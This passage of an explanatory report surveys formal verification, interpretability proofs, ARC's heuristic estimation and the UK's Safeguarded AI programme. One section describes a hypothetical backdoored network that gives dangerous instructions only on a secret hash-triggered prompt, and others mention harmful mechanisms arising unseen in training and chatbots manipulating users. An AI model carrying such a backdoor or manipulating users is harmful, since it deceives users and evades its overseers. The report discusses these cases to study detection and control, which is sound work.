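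The networks of Gross and colleagues had no ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analysed a layer of 512 of them in a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the layer approximates the integral

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

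where φ runs from −π to π and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right side is highest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so a bound on the error of numerical integration also limits the layer's error. Calculating it does not require running all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

People had to work out each of these explanations by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers as a combination of shared features. The paper gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof. Its main experiments use a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the networks of Gross and colleagues had.

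The recipe bounds the error layer by layer:

error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + (new error in layer l),

where K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If every constant were 2, ten layers would magnify an early error about a thousandfold. The bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons, but for the whole model they prove nothing. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while its errors in reconstructing the model's activity grew by about 20%. This reduces the new error but not the Lipschitz constants.

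Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified parts of larger models. Researchers often interpret a language model by studying a simpler stand-in for one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far these stand-ins can depart from the original when someone rephrases the input. For one layer of GPT-2, training the stand-in with verification in mind lowered the proved limit by about 90%. They also verified stand-ins for a version of Llama with about a billion parameters.

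Verifying a whole model would require the possible outputs of each block to lie inside the set of inputs verified for the next block. Ladner and Althoff have not achieved this, and at GPT-2's sixth layer their verified sets were about five times too small. Researchers have gone from thousands of parameters to about a billion when they study one layer at a time, but all the useful bounds on complete networks in this work are for single-layer networks.

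### Estimates that can be revised

Hilton considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks because proof is "too strict". A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Proving that no hidden pattern exists can be extremely hard. For example, almost everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

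ARC wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. ARC illustrates this with a sum of twenty numbers, each counted as 4.5 until an argument establishes its value. The first estimate is 90. Learning that one number is 5 raises it to 90.5, and learning that another is 4 brings it back to 90. With all twenty arguments, the estimate is exact.

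Hilton proposes comparing explanations by surprise accounting, which adds two quantities measured in bits: the number of coincidences the explanation has to point out, and how surprising the behaviour remains once one accepts the explanation. The results for the eight-input circuit follow.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
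| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the second row, an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 TRUE outputs is only mildly surprising. Of the last three rows, only the final one amounts to a proof. The totals also depend on what is treated as random. For example, counting one bit for the final OR assumes that AND and OR were equally likely.

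ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest of several numbers. The explanation roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy.

Such an estimate is not sound. If a proof gives an accuracy of 95%, the true accuracy is at least 95%, but an estimate of 99.9% could be too high by any amount. For example, suppose a circuit ends in an OR gate that combines two halves, both of which always output FALSE. An estimate based only on the OR gate, treating its inputs as independent and equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, would be that the circuit outputs TRUE 75% of the time, while the correct figure is zero.

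### Predicting behaviour without running the network

In 2025, ARC settled on the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation behind such a prediction could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm rather than a person would use it.

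A single neuron shows why this might be possible. If its input is a standard normal variable, the average output of max(0, x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling takes about 340,000 samples for a typical error of 0.001, whereas the formula gives the answer immediately. In a deep network the calculation is harder because the inputs to later neurons are only approximately normal.

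ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (an MLP is a plain feedforward network) describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers and tracks its main deviations from a normal distribution. For n neurons per layer, a fixed depth and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time at most proportional to n/ε². On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

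The results for rare events may matter more for safety. Drawing N samples gives almost no information about an event whose probability is far below 1/N. With about the same amount of computation, ARC's method was sometimes accurate to within 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/N.

So far, the method works only for networks with random weights. ARC expects that a trained network would need additional "advice" about which deviations to track, updated at every training step, but it does not yet have an algorithm for this. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and in practice it often takes longer than sampling because ARC has not optimized the code for real hardware. *Low probability estimation*, a talk that Hilton gave in 2025, provides some evidence from language models. It reports that methods using a small transformer's internals estimate the probability of rare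 outputs better than plain sampling does.

### When there is no guarantee

An estimate without a guarantee may fail in the cases where people most want a proof. Suppose someone has trained a network to give dangerous instructions only when a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a scrambled 256-bit summary, equals a secret value. A heuristic explanation would treat the hash as random and put the probability of this behaviour at 2⁻²⁵⁶. That may be an excellent estimate for random prompts, but someone who knows a prompt that triggers the behaviour can use it at any time. A sound verifier would find such a prompt or, much more likely, return "unknown", but it would not report the network as safe.

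The same problem can arise without an attacker. If training creates a harmful mechanism that nobody has pointed out, the default assumption is that it doesn't exist, so the estimate understates the risk. An estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. ARC's experiment used random Gaussian inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that a language model will receive, and that distribution may change after the model's release.

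ARC proposes building the explanation during training, so that it records each mechanism as it forms, including any backdoor. This would also help find dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests. Proofs about large networks currently establish almost nothing, so ARC's estimates would be useful even without a guarantee if they found failures that testing misses. ARC has not yet shown that its estimates can do this for a large trained network.

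## What researchers expect of verification for advanced AI

ARC turned to estimates because it considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Other researchers still want guarantees for advanced AI, but most of their plans no longer depend on proving much about the network itself.

### Christiano's two obstacles

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, discussed three ways to stop a machine-learning system from ever failing catastrophically: verification, training against attacks, and looking inside the network to understand it. He thought verification was difficult because large networks are complex and nobody can write down what they should do. Complexity might not rule out verification, in his view, if developers could train the network to be verifiable and only needed to verify an "easy" property that it satisfied by a wide margin. The lack of a specification at first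 looked like an "unfixable deal-breaker".

Certified training has since tested his view of complexity on a small scale. It has made good progress at small perturbation radii but very little at larger ones, where the margin for error is smaller.

Christiano's main idea for the specification was to use a second, slower model as a judge. Let C(x, y) be positive whenever the judge considers the output y to the input x catastrophic. The specification is then

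for all x in X, C(x, f(x)) ≤ 0.

This is precise enough for a verifier. But the judge is also a learned model, so the verifier has to bound f and C together, and any mistake the judge makes carries over to the proof. Christiano hoped to build a trustworthy judge in stages, starting with a simple model that people could trust and combining many uses of it into a stronger one. He found none of his ideas satisfactory alone and expected to combine partial solutions with other methods.

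### The network, its outputs and the software around it

Suppose a neural network drives a car at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, and the brakes can take at least a metres per second off the speed every second. The car can stop in time if

v²/(2a) ≤ d.

To prove the network safe, a verifier would have to show that the network's commands preserve this inequality for every camera image it might receive. That requires bounding the whole network's output over a set of images that nobody can define.

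A short program could instead check each command. Ten times a second, the network proposes an acceleration, and the program calculates the speed and distance a tenth of a second later. If the inequality would still hold, the car applies that acceleration. Otherwise it brakes fully. Full braking lowers v²/(2a) by at least the distance the car covers, so if the inequality holds at the start, it always holds, and the car never hits the obstacle. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would still apply if the network had a trillion parameters or its developers replaced it every week.

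Researchers can also prove properties of the conventional software in such a system, including the checking program and the operating system it runs on. Programmers can write this code in small parts that are easy to verify, which they cannot do with a trained network.

| Object of proof | What determines the computation | What a correct proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Its size, its unstable neurons and the breadth of the input set | Inputs outside the set |
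| Each output | The length of the output and the difficulty of the check | Harms that the check does not test for |
| The surrounding software | The length and design of the code | Harm that the network does through permitted actions |

Checking outputs scales because each check covers only the current input, not every possible input. It works well for mathematical proofs, which a small program can check regardless of how the AI system found them, but there is no such check for medical advice. The system also needs something safe to do when a check fails, which is harder for an aircraft than for a car because an aircraft cannot brake to a stop in mid-air. Outputs that each pass the check can still cause harm as a series, unless the check accounts for what could happen next, as the stopping-distance rule does.

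### Replacing the network with proven code

Two of the strongest advocates of provable safety, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, share the pessimists' view of proofs about the network itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they proposed using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then turning these into ordinary code that carries a proof of its own safety. Secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. They expected that the powerful systems people deploy this way would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify.

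Their plan assumes that neural networks are better than conventional software only at learning, and that conventional software could do a trained network's job about as efficiently. This is plausible for the small transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, since researchers found the formula it approximates. Nobody has done the same for a language model. The extracted program might also need as many constants as the network had parameters, in which case it might be no easier to verify.

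They also assume that AI will find proofs that are hard to discover but easy to check. The checker for one proof language, Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python. The search gets much easier if an AI system can split a proof into parts. For example, finding two separate proofs of length 30 takes about 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ steps, or two billion, while finding one of length 60 takes 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The AI-written proofs of 2026 support this assumption for software and mathematics, but for a large network even the shortest proof might be too long to check.

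Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is correct only if "proof" includes proofs of any length. A safe finite system always has a proof that goes through every state, but that proof may be too long to store. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

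They would have people write the specification, with help from AI. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as "nobody can access a computer without valid credentials", before trying to formalize "don't drive humanity extinct".

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave out much, but should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

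Verifying local robustness requires no world model, because the property concerns only a network's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, points out that such specifications cannot express physical safety. One of his examples of a physical safety specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To prove that the controller stays within this limit, a verifier needs a model of the people and machines around it.

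Such a guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. Let δ be the proved limit on the probability of harm when the world behaves as the model allows, and let η be the probability that it does not. Then

probability of harm ≤ δ + η.

If δ is one in a million and η is one in a hundred, the guarantee only limits the chance of failure in the real world to about 1%, and a better verifier would hardly lower that limit.

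Suppose the proof in the car example assumes that a is at least 5. At 20 metres per second, the checking program then lets the car come within 40 metres of the obstacle before braking. If ice reduces a to 2, stopping takes 100 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. The proof contains no error, but its assumption about a was false. The program also assumes that it knows the distance d. If a second neural network estimates d from a camera image, the car's safety depends on that network after all.

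### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

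He also considers a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He assumes the proof would require simulating the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what such a proof would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

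One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than his opponents made, since they had proposed machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier because an order to such a machine and the forbidden sequences are both strings of letters, so one can prove that a program rejects every order containing a listed sequence. The proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

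Omohundro replied that simulation is not the only way to predict a physical system. A mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k keeps the same total energy,

E = mv²/2 + kx²/2,

so its displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long it moves. One line of algebra covers the whole future. Engineers use similar arguments for controllers, but nobody has found one for the effect of a new virus on a human body. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by Nora Ammann, a critic asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. A proof that a chatbot never manipulates its users would seem to need one.

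Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on the approach, objected that its advocates do not promise a failure rate of zero. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports him, since it allows a limit on the probability of harm. But that limit depends on the world model, so Dickson's main objection still applies.

Another critic of Ammann's defence saw no point in monitoring a running system that already had a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because a monitor can detect that the brakes are weaker than the model assumed and switch to a more cautious controller. That reduces the risk from a wrong model, which no proof within the model can do.

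Dickson also asks how a user could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet. Cryptography and hardware inspections may help, but Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme still treats this as an open problem.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched that programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and a £59 million budget. Dalrymple planned to build a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a network that was easy to verify. If proving the network safe in advance would take exponential computation, a verifier could check its decisions as it ran, with a backup controller for decisions that failed the check. By the end of the programme, he wanted to show an AI system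 with such guarantees outperforming existing operations in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

In April 2025, nine teams were working on methods for uses like these, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

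According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects only against systems that people choose to run behind it. In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

ARIA cancelled its work on verifying a frontier-derived network before the main phase began, so the decision reveals little about whether such verification is possible. But the programme no longer plans the experiment that would have provided the most direct evidence.

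ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert teams, including on a crewed helicopter. Writing proofs by hand took so much work that the approach was limited to small systems, but AI may remove this limit. ARIA acknowledges in its *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) that verified software reduces only the cyber part of the attack surface.

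The programme still includes neural networks. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests instead training a second network to act as a certificate. The certificate assigns a number to every state of the system, somewhat like the energy of the spring, and if that number always falls as the controller acts, the system settles. Checking a certificate should take much less computation than finding one, but someone still has to prove that the number falls in every relevant state. The long quadrotor proof mentioned earlier was of this type.

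Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will most need to examine the specification and the assumptions.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Most of these forecasts use words like "soon" and "near-term", but some are specific enough to compare with events up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| AI may soon prove properties of programs much faster than people do (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) | Largely correct: Claude proved security properties of 123 software libraries |
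| AI will prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026 (experts cited by Omohundro, 2024) | Correct: AI systems now write research-level proofs that checking programs accept |
| Interpretability tools may turn what a network has learned into verified code (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) | Not achieved for any language model |
| No strong guarantees about AI in the physical world in the near term (Dickson, 2024) | No known counterexample |
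| A demonstration with quantitative guarantees in a field worth billions of pounds (Dalrymple, 2024) | Due by the end of 2027, but ARIA has dropped the funding round meant to lead to it |

The forecasts that came true concern mathematics and conventional software, where the specification is precise and a small program can check the proof. Progress has been much slower in extracting code from networks and modelling the physical world. In 2024, Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with theorem proving, but he expected modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck.

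Dalrymple also thought that, if the programme succeeded, it might take about ten years of research to make superhuman AI safe to use freely. He thought competing countries and companies might agree to wait for at most 15 years, until 2039. He assumed they would cooperate, which ARIA now considers less likely.
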